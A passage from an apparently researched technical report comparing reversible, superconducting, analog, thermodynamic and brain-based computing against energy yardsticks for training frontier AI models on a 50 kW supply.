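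The August result is better evidence because it was measured on a silicon chip, and the measured losses seem to include those in the resonator. But the size of the saving depends on the baseline, which the reports describe differently. Science News describes it as a regular chip, while Quantum Zeitgeist describes it as the same kind of test structure with an abrupt driver. The second baseline is more favourable to Vaire, because an ordinary adder doesn't need the extra gates of a reversible one. Either way, the test didn't cover a multiplier or a large memory, and conventional 22 nm circuits are far less efficient than those in current AI chips.

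If a chip as efficient as Rubin could recover energy this way, a net recovery factor of 1.1 for the whole machine would meet the near-frontier yardstick in FP4, and a factor of 57, which means recovering 98.2% of the energy, would meet the frontier yardstick. If the recovery also had to make up for the extra steps of reversible logic, the factors would double to about 2.2 and 115.

Vaire aims to build an AI processor nearly 4,000 times as efficient as conventional ones, according to eeNews Europe. Boing Boing (2025), citing IEEE Spectrum, reports that Earley expects this to take 10 to 15 years and that a planned mechanical resonator should recover 99.97% of the energy. That would be a recovery factor of about 3,300, before any losses in the logic.

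FirstPrinciples reports that Vaire plans to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. The second test chip was supposed to focus on the logic, which Earley said was deliberately simple in the first. Vaire's website lists press coverage up to September 2026 but no measurements from a second chip. That month, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) called the component promising but said that more demonstrations were needed.

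### Obstacles to a large adiabatic chip

Many comparisons leave out an advantage of conventional logic, which is that a gate uses almost no switching energy when its inputs stay the same. In a typical conventional circuit, only about a tenth of the transistors switch at each step, whereas the resonator drives an adiabatic gate on every cycle whether or not the data changes. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) assumes in its comparison that every gate is always active, and warns that lower activity in the conventional circuit would shrink the gain. A tenfold gain would disappear if only a tenth of the conventional gates switched.

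The multiplying circuits in an AI chip suit adiabatic logic well because they repeat the same operation and stay busy during pretraining. Rollouts suit it less well because they leave the arithmetic circuits idle more often. A designer could slow or stop the resonator during idle periods, but the run would then take longer.

Getting the slow voltage wave across a large chip is also difficult. Conventional chips use amplifiers to keep the clock signal sharp over long distances, but these would waste the energy that the resonator is meant to save. Ice River used passive wiring instead, which can distort the wave. Its engineers also did much of the design by hand because automated tools for such circuits barely exist. *RENESIS*, one attempt to fill that gap, converts an ordinary circuit into a reversible one in any of eight adiabatic styles and compares the energy recovered with the overhead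 of the extra wires, leftover outputs and backward steps.

Outside engineers see Ice River as real but early progress. Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. Aatmesh Shrivastava of Northeastern University expects adoption to take a long time because reversible chips are slow, and notes that adding more chips to compensate raises the price.

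### Computing at four kelvins

The first proposal for building reversible logic, by Konstantin Likharev in 1977, used superconductors. These materials carry current without resistance when they are cold enough, so the wires between gates lose almost no energy. The switches are Josephson junctions, pairs of superconductors separated by a thin barrier. In single flux quantum (SFQ) logic, the most common kind of superconducting logic, a junction releases a tiny voltage pulse of fixed size when it switches. At a typical current of 0.1 milliamps, each switching event uses about 0.2 aJ. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of unconventional hardware, says that networks built this way can run at tens to hundreds of gigahertz.

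A related circuit, the adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron (AQFP), uses much less energy per switch. It stores a bit as the direction of a current in a superconducting loop. At first the current has one stable state. A slowly rising control current creates two, one for each direction, and a weak input signal determines which one the loop settles into. The change is gradual, so the loop releases little heat.

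*Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026) calls AQFP the most energy-efficient superconducting logic. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites work by Yoshikawa and colleagues, who measured a loss of 10 × 10^-21 joules in 2013 and built an 8-bit adder in 2019 that lost 24 kT per junction. At 4 K, 24 kT is about 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, which is 35 times the Landauer limit at that temperature. The group has also published a reversible AQFP gate, to which the limit doesn't apply.

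### The refrigerator's share of the 50 kilowatts

Superconducting circuits have to stay at around 4 K. The Landauer limit is 75 times lower there than at 300 K, but even an ideal refrigerator would use enough energy to cancel that gain, and real refrigerators use much more. Large helium plants use a few hundred watts for each watt of heat they remove, and small laboratory coolers use several thousand.

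At 500 watts per watt, a 50 kW supply can keep a circuit cold only if the circuit gives off no more than 100 watts. The one-year budget for Grok 4 allows 3.2 fJ per operation at the wall socket, which leaves just 6.3 aJ at 4 K. The budget for V4-Pro's pretraining leaves about 325 aJ. Dividing these by the energy per switch shows how many junctions could switch for each operation:

| Logic | Energy per junction at 4 K | With cooling | Switches per FLOP, near-frontier yardstick | Switches per FLOP, frontier yardstick |
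|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFQ | 0.2 aJ | 100 aJ | 1,600 | 30 |
| AQFP, as in the 2019 adder | 0.0013 aJ | 0.7 aJ | 245,000 | 4,800 |

A 4-bit multiplier in CMOS has about 300 transistors. A superconducting chip might switch ten times as many junctions per operation, or 3,000, counting control circuits and the extra junctions that keep signals in step. At that count, AQFP logic would reach about 5 × 10^14 FLOP/J with cooling included and finish Grok 4's training in a little under eight months. SFQ logic would reach 3.3 × 10^12 FLOP/J, which is no better than today's best AI chips. If the refrigerator used 1,000 watts to remove each watt of heat instead of 500, the AQFP machine would take about 15 months and not meet the yardstick.

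AQFP could therefore plausibly meet the frontier yardstick. The estimate uses a loss per junction that researchers measured in a working circuit, whereas Sandia's equivalent figure for adiabatic CMOS comes from a model. But the AQFP estimate assumes that a complete processor would lose no more energy per junction than an 8-bit adder did, and it leaves out memory and the electronics that connect the cold circuit to the outside.

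The size of the machine is a more immediate problem. *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* mentions a fabricated superconducting chip with about 100,000 junctions, while an H100 has 80 billion transistors. If each junction switched a billion times a second, pretraining V4-Pro in a year would take about 9 million such chips, and Grok 4 would take about 480 million. A faster clock would reduce the number of chips, but AQFP circuits, like adiabatic CMOS, release more heat per operation when they run faster.

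Nobody has come close to training a language model on such hardware. Earlier AQFP networks classified images, and *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* describes its design as the first known for a generative model on superconducting circuits.

Other engineers want to use superconductors only to store energy. *Scaling up Reversible Logic with HKI Superconducting Inductors* (2025) shows how to plan such a circuit, starting from an ordinary CMOS design and replacing the lossy coils in its resonators with superconducting ones. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) reports that a design of this type would carry about 29/30 of its energy over from one clock cycle to the next. At 4 K, even an ideal refrigerator would use more energy than this 30-fold reduction saves. The design makes more sense for electronics that have to be cold anyway, such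 as the control circuits of some quantum computers.

Memory may be the hardest part to cool. Superconducting memories hold very little data, though inventors are still working on them, and Frank has a patent on a reversible one. The 19 terabytes needed to train V4-Pro would almost certainly stay in ordinary chips at a higher temperature. *Beyond Silicon* points out that superconducting circuits use signals of a few thousandths of a volt and ordinary chips use about a volt, so converting between them takes energy. The cold processor would therefore have to reuse each number thousands of times, as the best conventional chip would, and would also use energy for the conversion.

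## Analog and thermodynamic machines

All the machines discussed so far store the model's parameters in memory and move them to the arithmetic circuits as bits. Moving them uses much of the energy in today's chips, and could use most of it in the best possible conventional chip. Analog hardware can do the arithmetic inside the memory, using voltages or currents to represent numbers. Thermodynamic computers, a related kind of machine, compute with thermal noise, which other computers use energy to suppress.

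Both kinds look extremely efficient on paper. Most of the published savings, however, are for running finished models, and the models are tiny.

### Multiplying with a grid of resistors

An in-memory computing chip stores each parameter, or weight, as the conductance of a small cell, which is how easily current flows through the cell. The cells sit where the horizontal and vertical wires of a grid cross. To multiply a list of numbers by the grid of weights, the chip applies a voltage proportional to each number to a separate horizontal wire. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is the voltage times the conductance, so each cell does one multiplication. The currents from all the cells on a vertical wire flow together, which adds up the products.

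Suppose two horizontal wires carry 0.1 and 0.2 volts, and their cells on one vertical wire have conductances of 1 and 2 microsiemens (a siemens is one amp per volt). The currents through the cells are 0.1 and 0.4 microamps, and the vertical wire carries their sum, 0.5 microamps. The weights don't have to move, and if the reading lasts 10 nanoseconds, the two cells release about 0.9 femtojoules (fJ) of heat. That is 0.23 fJ for each of the four operations, about the same as Ho and colleagues' central limit for conventional 4-bit arithmetic.

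A conductance can't be negative, so the chip represents negative weights by subtracting a reference grid's current. Applying voltages to the vertical wires and reading currents from the horizontal ones runs the grid in reverse, which does the multiplication that training needs to pass errors back through a layer.

*Making Analog Training Scale* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found such grids tens or even hundreds of times as energy-efficient as digital hardware. A 2019 design study it cites aimed for 10^16 operations per joule, about 30 times the frontier yardstick, but that was a design target for running finished models, not for training them. Measurements of a whole working chip, including its supporting circuits, are much harder to find, and Wu and colleagues include none with their own training results.

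### What the converters use

The rest of the computer is digital, so one converter has to turn each incoming number into a voltage, and another has to turn each outgoing current back into bits. A grid of 1,000 × 1,000 cells needs 1,000 conversions in and 1,000 out for a million multiply-adds. A multiply-add counts as two operations, so each pair of conversions serves 2,000 operations. Training Grok 4 in a year on 50 kilowatts allows about 3.2 fJ per operation, so each pair of conversions could use at most about 6 picojoules (pJ), even if the grid and everything else used no energy.

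Whether that is enough depends mainly on precision. Thermal noise makes the voltage on a capacitor jitter. Each extra bit of precision halves the steps that the converter has to tell apart, so the jitter must halve too. That takes four times the capacitance, and charging it takes four times the energy. If the jitter may be as large as the rounding error, the minimum is roughly:

energy per conversion ≈ 12 kT × 4^bits

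This gives 3 fJ for 8 bits, 13 fJ for 9 bits and 210 pJ for 16 bits. Real converters use more.

Wu and colleagues simulated 16-bit input converters and 9-bit output converters. With a 1,000-wide grid, the 16-bit converters alone would limit the chip to about 10^13 FLOP/J, just above the near-frontier yardstick and about a thirtieth of the frontier one. A chip can also represent a number by the length of a pulse instead of its voltage, but a 16-bit number then takes up to 65,536 time steps. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that converters this precise could use a lot of energy, but they didn't model that energy and don't claim a verified saving. Analog training could save a great deal of energy if 8-bit converters were precise enough, a question they leave to future work.

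### Why training is harder than running

Most analog demonstrations run models that a digital computer trained. A finished model's weights stay fixed, so the developer can write them to the chip once and then adjust the model to suit the chip's flaws. In training, the weights keep changing, so an adjustment that suits one set may not suit the next. Errors also build up, because each faulty update affects all the later ones.

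Writing values to the cells is the weakest part of the technology. Electrical pulses raise or lower a cell's conductance in small steps, whose size depends on the cell's current state and the direction of the change. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States*, say that training typically needs at least 8-bit cells, which have 256 levels. Many promising devices, such as ReRAM memory, offer only about 4 bits, or 16 levels. To work around this, they use several grids, each of which learns to correct the error left by the ones before it. This requires extra hardware, but it worked better on standard image-classification tests than other analog training methods for such coarse cells.

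Better cells would help too. *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026) describes a molecular cell with 14 bits of precision, or more than 16,000 levels. In its test, a simulated 64 × 10 grid of these cells learned to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 small images, which were shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels to fit. Accuracy peaked at 97.5% and was 95.3% at the end of training, against about 96.1% for an ordinary digital version. That suggests the cells are precise enough for a small task, but a test with 640 weights can't show much about a network with a trillion.

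Wu and colleagues come closest to analog training of a language model. In a simulation based on measurements of real electrochemical memory cells, they trained transformers with 6.8 million to 123.6 million parameters from scratch on web text. According to their survey, most studies of analog training have used models with no more than a few million parameters. The simulated analog models learned, but less well than digital ones. In one comparison, the analog model's prediction error was 4.87 and the digital model's was 4.55. Based on the study's fit of error to model size, the analog model would need about a third more parameters to match the digital one.

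More encouragingly, the analog models' error fell almost as fast with size as the digital models' did. It was proportional to N^-0.231 for the analog models and N^-0.238 for the digital ones, where N is the number of parameters. But the main experiments had only one run at each size, so the uncertainty in those exponents is unknown. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter for this kind of experiment, the largest run took only about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP, a five-millionth of V4-Pro's pretraining.

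### The third of the work that stays digital

Wu and colleagues reached this scale by leaving part of the training to digital circuits. Of the six operations per parameter per token in the rule of thumb, two make the prediction, two pass the errors back through the layers, and two work out how each weight should change. The analog grids did the first four, and the digital circuits worked out the weight changes because those calculations are much more sensitive to rounding.

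The corrections from different examples mostly cancel. If one example calls for a change of +10.0 and another for −9.9, the total is only 0.1, and a small rounding error in either number can be larger than that. In a digital test on a small model trained on Shakespeare, storing the weights in 8 bits did almost no harm, but storing the corrections in 8 bits badly damaged learning. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in FP8, an 8-bit format, so careful scaling can apparently avoid much of this damage. An analog grid that added up the corrections itself would have fewer ways to avoid it.

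The digital circuits also control when to write to a cell. Suppose the smallest step a cell can take is 0.001 and each update is 0.0003. Every update would be lost if the controller sent it straight to the cell, so the controller adds the updates up in a digital buffer. After four updates the buffer holds 0.0012, and the controller sends one pulse and keeps the remaining 0.0002. It doesn't check whether the pulse had the intended effect, because checking takes time and energy. The next prediction uses whatever conductance the cell ended up with, so later corrections can make up for some of the error.

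Writing to the cells rarely also reduces wear, which is why earlier researchers avoided sending every example's correction straight to them. With batches of 30 million tokens, V4-Pro's pretraining would take about a million updates. If the chip instead wrote to a cell for every token that used it, each cell in V4-Pro's experts would need about 500 billion writes.

But this division of work limits how much energy the machine can save. Even if the analog two-thirds took no energy, the whole machine could be at most three times as efficient as its digital part. If that part were as efficient as Nvidia's Rubin in FP16, a 50 kW machine would take at least 3.2 years to pretrain V4-Pro and 165 years for a Grok 4-sized run. With no analog part, 50 kW of Rubins could pretrain V4-Pro in 2.2 years by doing everything in FP8. If the digital third could use FP8 as well, the analog machine's minimum would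 fall to about 9 months for V4-Pro and 38 years for the Grok 4-sized run. The machine would still need most of V4-Pro's 19 terabytes of digital memory, to hold the buffer and the optimiser's running averages.

Photonic chips multiply with light instead of current. A component represents a weight by the fraction of a beam it lets through, and a detector adds up the light that reaches it. Light loses little energy on the way, but the chip has to convert every number from bits to light and back, so wide grids and coarse converters matter as much as they do in electronics. Optical components are also far larger than memory cells, so a large model's weights would have to come from electronic memory. The developers of Taichi, a photonic chip described in *Science* in 2024, claim 1.6 × 10^14 operations per joule, half the frontier yardstick, but that doesn't establish that a complete system could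 train a language model that efficiently. Patel and Singh conclude that photonic hardware is promising but not ready for production at frontier scale, and that graphics processors remain the main hardware for training.

### Drawing samples from thermal noise

A thermodynamic computer is a set of electrical circuits whose state fluctuates randomly because of thermal noise. Each state has an energy E, and its probability in equilibrium is proportional to e^(-E/kT), so low-energy states are the most likely. A designer programs the machine by choosing how strongly the circuits influence one another, so that the likely states represent useful answers.

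The company Normal Computing has built a machine of this kind with eight cells. Tkachenko describes it as an analog processor that draws random samples and inverts matrices. Inverting a matrix, a square grid of numbers, is the equivalent of finding 1/*a* for a number *a*. Noise can do this in a single cell. If a spring of stiffness *a* holds a part in place, thermal motion gives the part's position a variance of kT/*a*, so measuring the variance gives 1/*a*. With eight coupled cells, the way their voltages vary together gives the inverse of an 8 × 8 matrix.

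That matrix has 64 entries, while each matrix in V4-Pro's experts has 22 million. Inversion is also a poor match for training a language model, which consists almost entirely of multiplying matrices and uses inversion only in a few optimisers. The processor shows that real hardware can use noise to do useful arithmetic, but it provides no basis for a 50 kW estimate.

Generating images suits noisy machines better. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, learns from pictures to which a program has added noise in small steps. It learns to undo each step, and can then turn pure noise into a new picture. *Generative thermodynamic computing* (Whitelam, 2025) proposes a computer in which the couplings between circuits do this denoising, so a picture would form as the circuits' state changed, without a neural network to guide them.

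### Extropic's factor of 10,000

Extropic, an American company, has made the best-known claim for such hardware. *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a chip of the company's design could match a graphics processor on a simple image task using about 10,000 times less energy. The task was to generate pictures like those in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, with every pixel reduced to black or white. Performance was measured by how closely the generated pictures, as a group, resembled real ones.

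The design is a 70 × 70 grid of cells, each either on or off. Most cells connect to 12 others. At each update, a cell adds up the influence of its neighbours and switches on or off at random, with odds that depend on the total. The cells are coloured like a chessboard, and each connects only to cells of the opposite colour, so half the cells can update at once.

Earlier machines of this type tried to capture all the data in one energy landscape, with a valley for each kind of picture. The better the landscape fitted the data, the higher the ridges between the valleys became, and the longer the machine took to cross from one to another. Extropic's design uses a chain of up to eight simpler landscapes instead, each of which removes some of the noise. The energy per picture is then:

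8 steps × 250 rounds × 4,900 cells × 2 fJ ≈ 2 × 10^-8 J

Nobody has built this chip. The models ran in simulation on graphics processors, and the largest had about 50,000 cells. The company has built and measured the circuit that produces the random bits, which takes about 100 nanoseconds per independent bit and uses about 0.35 fJ. The rest of the 2 fJ, which covers the neighbours' influence, the clock and communication between cells, was calculated. Jelinčič and colleagues call the total a reasonable order-of-magnitude estimate.

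The choice of comparison chip also makes the saving look larger. The estimate for the graphics processor uses Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, at its 32-bit rate of 19.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s and 400 watts, or 4.9 × 10^10 FLOP/J. Rubin's peak is 36 times higher in FP16 and about 300 times higher in FP4. If the image generators worked as well in those formats, the factor of 10,000 would shrink to about 280 in FP16 or 30 in FP4. However, the estimate assumes that the A100 always runs at its peak, which understates the energy it would use in practice.

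The advantage was smaller on a harder task, generating small colour photographs like those in a set called CIFAR-10. For this, the researchers added a neural network that translated between the photographs and the on-off cells. The combined system matched a purely neural generator whose network was ten times larger, and would use about a tenth of the energy. The saving is limited because the remaining network still has to run on an ordinary chip. Jelinčič and colleagues describe this as a first attempt and expect to improve on it. They say it would be naive to expect a grid with convenient wiring to model arbitrarily complex data by itself. In their tests, adding cells without adding connections sometimes made the results worse.

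The 2 fJ per update doesn't measure how efficiently the chip could run a language model. One update does the work of about 12 multiply-adds, so converting the figure to FLOP/J would make the chip about 40 times as efficient as the frontier yardstick requires. But a sample takes hundreds of rounds of updates, most of which only remove the influence of the cells' starting states, and nobody has a language model that runs this way. An ordinary language model needs randomness only to pick each token from the probabilities it has calculated, and almost all the energy goes into calculating those probabilities.

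The 10,000-fold estimate also covers only generating a picture, not training. To train such a model, the machine samples its cells twice, once with the training picture held in place and once without it, and adjusts the connections according to the difference. Extropic's chip could in principle do this sampling, but the paper gives no energy estimate for a training run. The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use* reports that scaling to larger AI tasks is unresolved.

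Normal Computing's *AI inference needs new hardware* raises the commercial objection that hardware based on random bits requires users to train new models for it. The company is promoting its own hardware, so it has an interest in the argument, but the point is fair, because a developer who wants a model like Claude would first have to invent one that suits the chip.

### Training in simulation

A thermodynamic computer can also copy an existing neural network. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (Whitelam, 2025) describes one way to do this. Whitelam started with a small network that recognised 97.3% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST test set. For each image, he recorded the values inside the network and defined an ideal path for the thermodynamic computer's parts to follow from zero towards those values. He then adjusted the couplings to maximise the chance that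 noise would carry the parts along that path. This resembles distillation, with the network as the teacher.

The resulting computer had 74 moving parts and 63,143 adjustable parameters, and it recognised 92.0% of the digits. Whitelam estimates that a physical version would need about 10^5 kT, or 0.4 fJ, per image. The teacher needs 26,432 multiply-adds per image, which at 1 pJ each comes to 26 nJ, more than 10^7 times as much energy.

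Newer digital chips would reduce that advantage only a little, since Rubin in FP4 needs 0.13 pJ per multiply-add. Reading out the answer could reduce it far more. According to the formula for converters, reading ten outputs at 8-bit precision takes at least 8 million kT, about 80 times the estimate for the whole computation. Coarser readings could be enough for a classifier, which only has to find the largest output. A language model passes thousands of values from layer to layer, and a machine that converted them at every layer would lose much of the advantage.

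The more serious limitation for the 50 kW question is that all the training took place on a digital computer, which also had to train the teacher first. The training took just under a million simulated paths, far fewer than the 10^13 that an earlier method needed, but the physical machine would save energy only after training. Tkachenko's minimum for learning in a physical network, a few kT per parameter, suggests that a machine could use much less energy by learning in its own hardware, which Whitelam's method doesn't do.

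### Models that tolerate errors

Low-energy devices tend to make errors. Designers of ordinary digital chips could save energy by lowering the voltage, but they keep it high enough that practically every operation is correct. If a model could learn to tolerate errors, the chip could run at a lower voltage.

McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) tested this in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, using 40,000 GPU-hours of training on simulated faulty digital hardware. McCourt and Chuang also worked on Extropic's design. The simulated chip does its arithmetic at a voltage too low for perfect reliability, but it checks the results by carrying a small remainder along with each number, as in an old method for checking arithmetic by hand. For example, dividing 23 and 17 by 7 leaves remainders of 2 and 3, which multiply to 6. Dividing 391 by 7 also leaves 6, so 23 × 17 = 391 passes the check. The chip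 runs this kind of check after every four multiply-adds. If the remainders disagree, it discards those four products and continues.

A large, unpredictable error thus becomes a few missing terms in a long sum. In the paper's example, checking for errors adds only a few per cent to the circuit, whereas correcting them in hardware could take more energy than the arithmetic. To imitate such a chip, the researchers trained thousands of language models, with 8 million to 930 million parameters, while randomly setting blocks of four numbers to zero with a probability of up to 20%.

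Models trained without faults performed poorly when faults appeared, and beyond a certain fault rate, more training could make them worse. Models trained with faults lost almost no performance until the fault rate exceeded the rate used in training.

McCourt and colleagues measured how much capacity this tolerance uses up by asking how large a fault-free model would have to be to perform equally well. If a model with 100 million parameters matches a fault-free one with 60 million, its useful capacity is 60%. As the models grew, useful capacity first fell and then, beyond a certain size, began to recover. If the models had simply kept more and more copies of everything, useful capacity would have kept falling. The recovery suggests that they learned something more like the efficient error-correcting codes that engineers use, in which the share of spare capacity stays fixed however large the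 system grows.

If the trend continues, it could make the lowest-voltage chips usable. Frank and Edwards set their limit at 40 attojoules per gate instead of 10 because of thermal noise. At 10 attojoules, a 50 kW machine running at peak could in principle do Grok 4's training in about seven months instead of 2.3 years.

That would require all of training to tolerate faults, but the experiment tested only part of it. The researchers inserted faults while a model made its predictions, which takes a third of the arithmetic in training. They added no faults to the calculations that pass errors back and work out the corrections, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest that the corrections are the most fragile part. If the predictions were the only part that could run at the lower voltage, the saving would be a quarter, and the 2.3 years would become 1.7.

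The higher a chip's fault rate, the more text a model trained on it needs to reach the same performance, and the percentage of extra text grows as the run gets longer. A chip that used a quarter of the energy per operation would save only half the energy if the model needed twice as many tokens. The extra training matters less to a company that trains a model once and then runs it for millions of customers, and McCourt and colleagues accordingly make their energy claim for inference.

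They want to test the idea on models with 10^11 parameters, but their largest models are about a hundredth of that size. They couldn't determine whether useful capacity would level off or collapse at the larger size. They estimate that finding out would take around 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of the computing that went into Grok 4.

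## The human brain: general intelligence learned on 20 watts

Analog circuits that learn in their own hardware are still at an early stage, but the human brain already works this way. It stores what it has learned in the same parts that do the computing, works despite a lot of noise, and runs on about 20 watts.

A brain running at 20 watts for thirty years uses 1.9 × 10^10 joules, or about 5.3 MWh. In those thirty years, a person can learn to speak, drive, write software and practise medicine. A 50 kW supply delivers the same energy in 4.4 days, and at the average American residential price it costs about $955. It is therefore physically possible for general intelligence to develop on about an eightieth of the energy that a 50 kW supply delivers in a year.

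The brain also depends on a body, as chips depend on pumps and power supplies. A whole person uses about 100 watts, which raises the thirty-year total to 26 MWh. Fifty kilowatts would still supply that much energy in 22 days.

This argument shows that some physical system can do the job, but not how to build one. Comparing the brain with the other machines also requires estimating how much computation it does, in FLOP.

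### From synapses to FLOP

The brain has nearly 100 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along the neuron's output fibre, the axon, to synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There it usually releases chemicals that raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. If the voltage gets high enough, that neuron produces a spike too. Learning changes the strength of the synapses, so they are the brain's nearest equivalent to a model's parameters.

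The usual estimate multiplies the number of synapses by how often spikes reach them and by the arithmetic needed to imitate each event. The philosopher Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and arrived at these ranges:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

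Many earlier estimates assumed that each neuron spikes 10 to 100 times per second. Carlsmith prefers lower rates because spikes use a lot of energy. He cites a calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

The low figure of one FLOP per spike counts only the addition of the synapse's strength to the next neuron's voltage. Eight-bit numbers should be precise enough for this, since most estimates Carlsmith collected put a synapse's strength at about 5 bits or less. The high figure of 100 FLOP also allows for how a spike's effect rises and fades, and for processes neuroscientists may have missed.

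The range could still be too low, because a computer would also have to calculate when each neuron fires. A simple model of a neuron needs around 10^4 FLOP/s, or 10^15 for the whole brain. A more detailed model needs about 10^6, or 10^17 for the whole brain. Some neural networks that imitate single neurons use 10^7 to 10^10 FLOP/s per cell, which would mean 10^18 to 10^21 for the whole brain.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21. These figures are estimates of how fast a computer would have to be to do the brain's tasks, given the right software. The brain hardly does floating-point arithmetic, so Carlsmith compares the estimate to looking at a steel bridge and working out how many bricks would be enough to build another. The evidence is also thin. At the time of his report,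 researchers still couldn't properly simulate the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons, even though they had had a map of its wiring for over 30 years.

### The brain against the two yardsticks

Dividing 10^15 FLOP/s by 20 watts gives 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J. That is about eight times the near-frontier yardstick and a sixth of the frontier yardstick. Counting the whole body's power lowers the result to 10^13 FLOP/J, still above the near-frontier yardstick.

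Over thirty years, 10^15 FLOP/s adds up to about 10^24 FLOP, which is also Forethought's figure for a human lifetime of learning. That is about a tenth of the compute used to pretrain V4-Pro and a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

The table shows how the comparison changes across Carlsmith's range. The last column gives the time that 50 kW of Nvidia's Rubin chips, working in FP8 at 40% utilisation, would need to do as much arithmetic as a brain does in thirty years.

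| Brain's computing (FLOP/s) | FLOP/J at 20 W | FLOP in 30 years | Grok 4 on 50 kW at this efficiency | 30 brain-years on 20 Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | 10^22 | 630 years | 19 hours |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 10^24 | 6 years | 11 weeks |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 10^26 | 23 days | 21 years |

The energy is the same in every row, so a higher estimate of the brain's computing implies more efficient hardware but less efficient learning. At 10^13 FLOP/s, the brain's hardware is hardly more efficient than the site that trained Grok 4, and its whole advantage is that it learns from very little computing. At 10^17 FLOP/s, its hardware is 16 times as efficient as the frontier yardstick requires, but a lifetime of learning takes as much computing as a frontier training run.

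At the central estimate, 20 chips already on sale could do as much arithmetic as a human brain does in a lifetime in less than three months. The main obstacle is that nobody knows how to write a program that learns as a person does. The machine would also need about five times as much memory, because storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses takes 100 terabytes.

Moving that much data is also a problem. Jacob Cannell's post *Brain Efficiency* calculates that moving 10^15 bits of synapse strengths 3 centimetres from memory to a processor would take about 3,000 joules. Doing so 100 times a second would draw 300 kW, six times the household supply. A brain avoids this because each synapse computes where its strength is stored, so only the spikes have to travel. A group of ordinary chips can reduce the problem by running many copies of the network at once, with all the copies sharing each read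 from memory. Cannell suggests running 1,000 copies on about 1,000 graphics processors.

### Few words, many synapses

People learn from far less text than language models do. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell estimates that a person thinks at about 10 tokens per second, or about 10 billion tokens in thirty years. DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, about 3,300 times as many.

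At 10 tokens per second, a person would need about 100,000 years to read V4-Pro's training text, and their brain would use 18 GWh. Chips as efficient as those at Grok 4's site would use about 6 GWh to pretrain V4-Pro on the same text. The brain therefore uses about 2 joules per token and the chips about 0.7. By this measure, the brain saves energy only because it needs so few tokens. The comparison overstates the energy the brain uses for reading a little, because the brain also has to see, hear and move the body at the same time.

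The brain's size may be part of the reason it can learn from so little text. If we treat each synapse as a parameter, the rule of thumb for pretraining gives:

6 × 10^14 parameters × 10^10 tokens = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about 60% of the computing for V4-Pro's pretraining, even though V4-Pro uses only 49 billion parameters per token. More generally, Cannell argues that a developer could use similar amounts of computing to train a brain-sized model on one lifetime of experience or to train a model a hundredth of the size for much longer. But no developer has trained a language model with 10^14 parameters, so it's unclear whether one would learn as much from 10 billion tokens as a person does.

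People also learn from much more than words. Cannell estimates that a lifetime of sights and sounds, well compressed, holds about as much information as the brain's synapses can store at 5 bits each. For 10^14 synapses, that is 5 × 10^14 bits. V4-Pro's training text, at 12 bits per token, holds about 4 × 10^14 bits. By this count, a person and the model receive similar amounts of data, though much of what a person sees is repetitive and teaches little.

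The brain probably isn't the best possible learner either. Forethought points out that people spend only a small fraction of their time on focused study, and that evolution found the brain's design by blind search.

### How close is the brain to a physical limit?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the brain's hardware is also far from the best possible. In a passage that Cannell quotes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Yudkowsky estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows. He attributes this to the thousands of ions that neurons have to pump in and out of every stretch of fibre before they can fire again.

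Carlsmith's central estimate leads to a similar ratio. At body temperature, the Landauer limit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased, so 20 watts could power 6.7 × 10^21 erasures a second. (Carlsmith cites an estimate by Anders Sandberg that is more than twice as high because it uses too small a value for the limit.) If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s and each operation erases 10 bits, it needs 10^16 erasures a second, and 20 watts is about 670,000 times the minimum power. At 1,000 bits per operation, the rough count for ordinary logic gates, the ratio falls to about 6,700.

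Cannell thinks this is the wrong comparison. He argues that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the energy limit for a machine of its size and wiring. He starts with the wires, which take up most of the brain's volume, and pictures each one as a row of tiles about a nanometre long. Each tile copies the bit from the tile before it and erases its own old value. To do this reliably, he says, a tile must use about 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 joules), which is about 55 times the Landauer limit. Rounded down, that gives:

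10^-19 J per nanometre × 10^6 nanometres = 10^-13 J, or 100 fJ, per bit per millimetre

For about a billion metres of wiring carrying 10 bits a second, the total is:

10^12 millimetres × 10 bits per second × 10^-13 J ≈ 1 watt

Less reliable signals with error correction would take about 0.1 watts. Cannell adds 0.1 to 1 watt for the synapses and compares the total with the 10 watts he assumes for the whole brain. Real chip wires also use 10 to 100 fJ per bit per millimetre, which he takes as support for the model.

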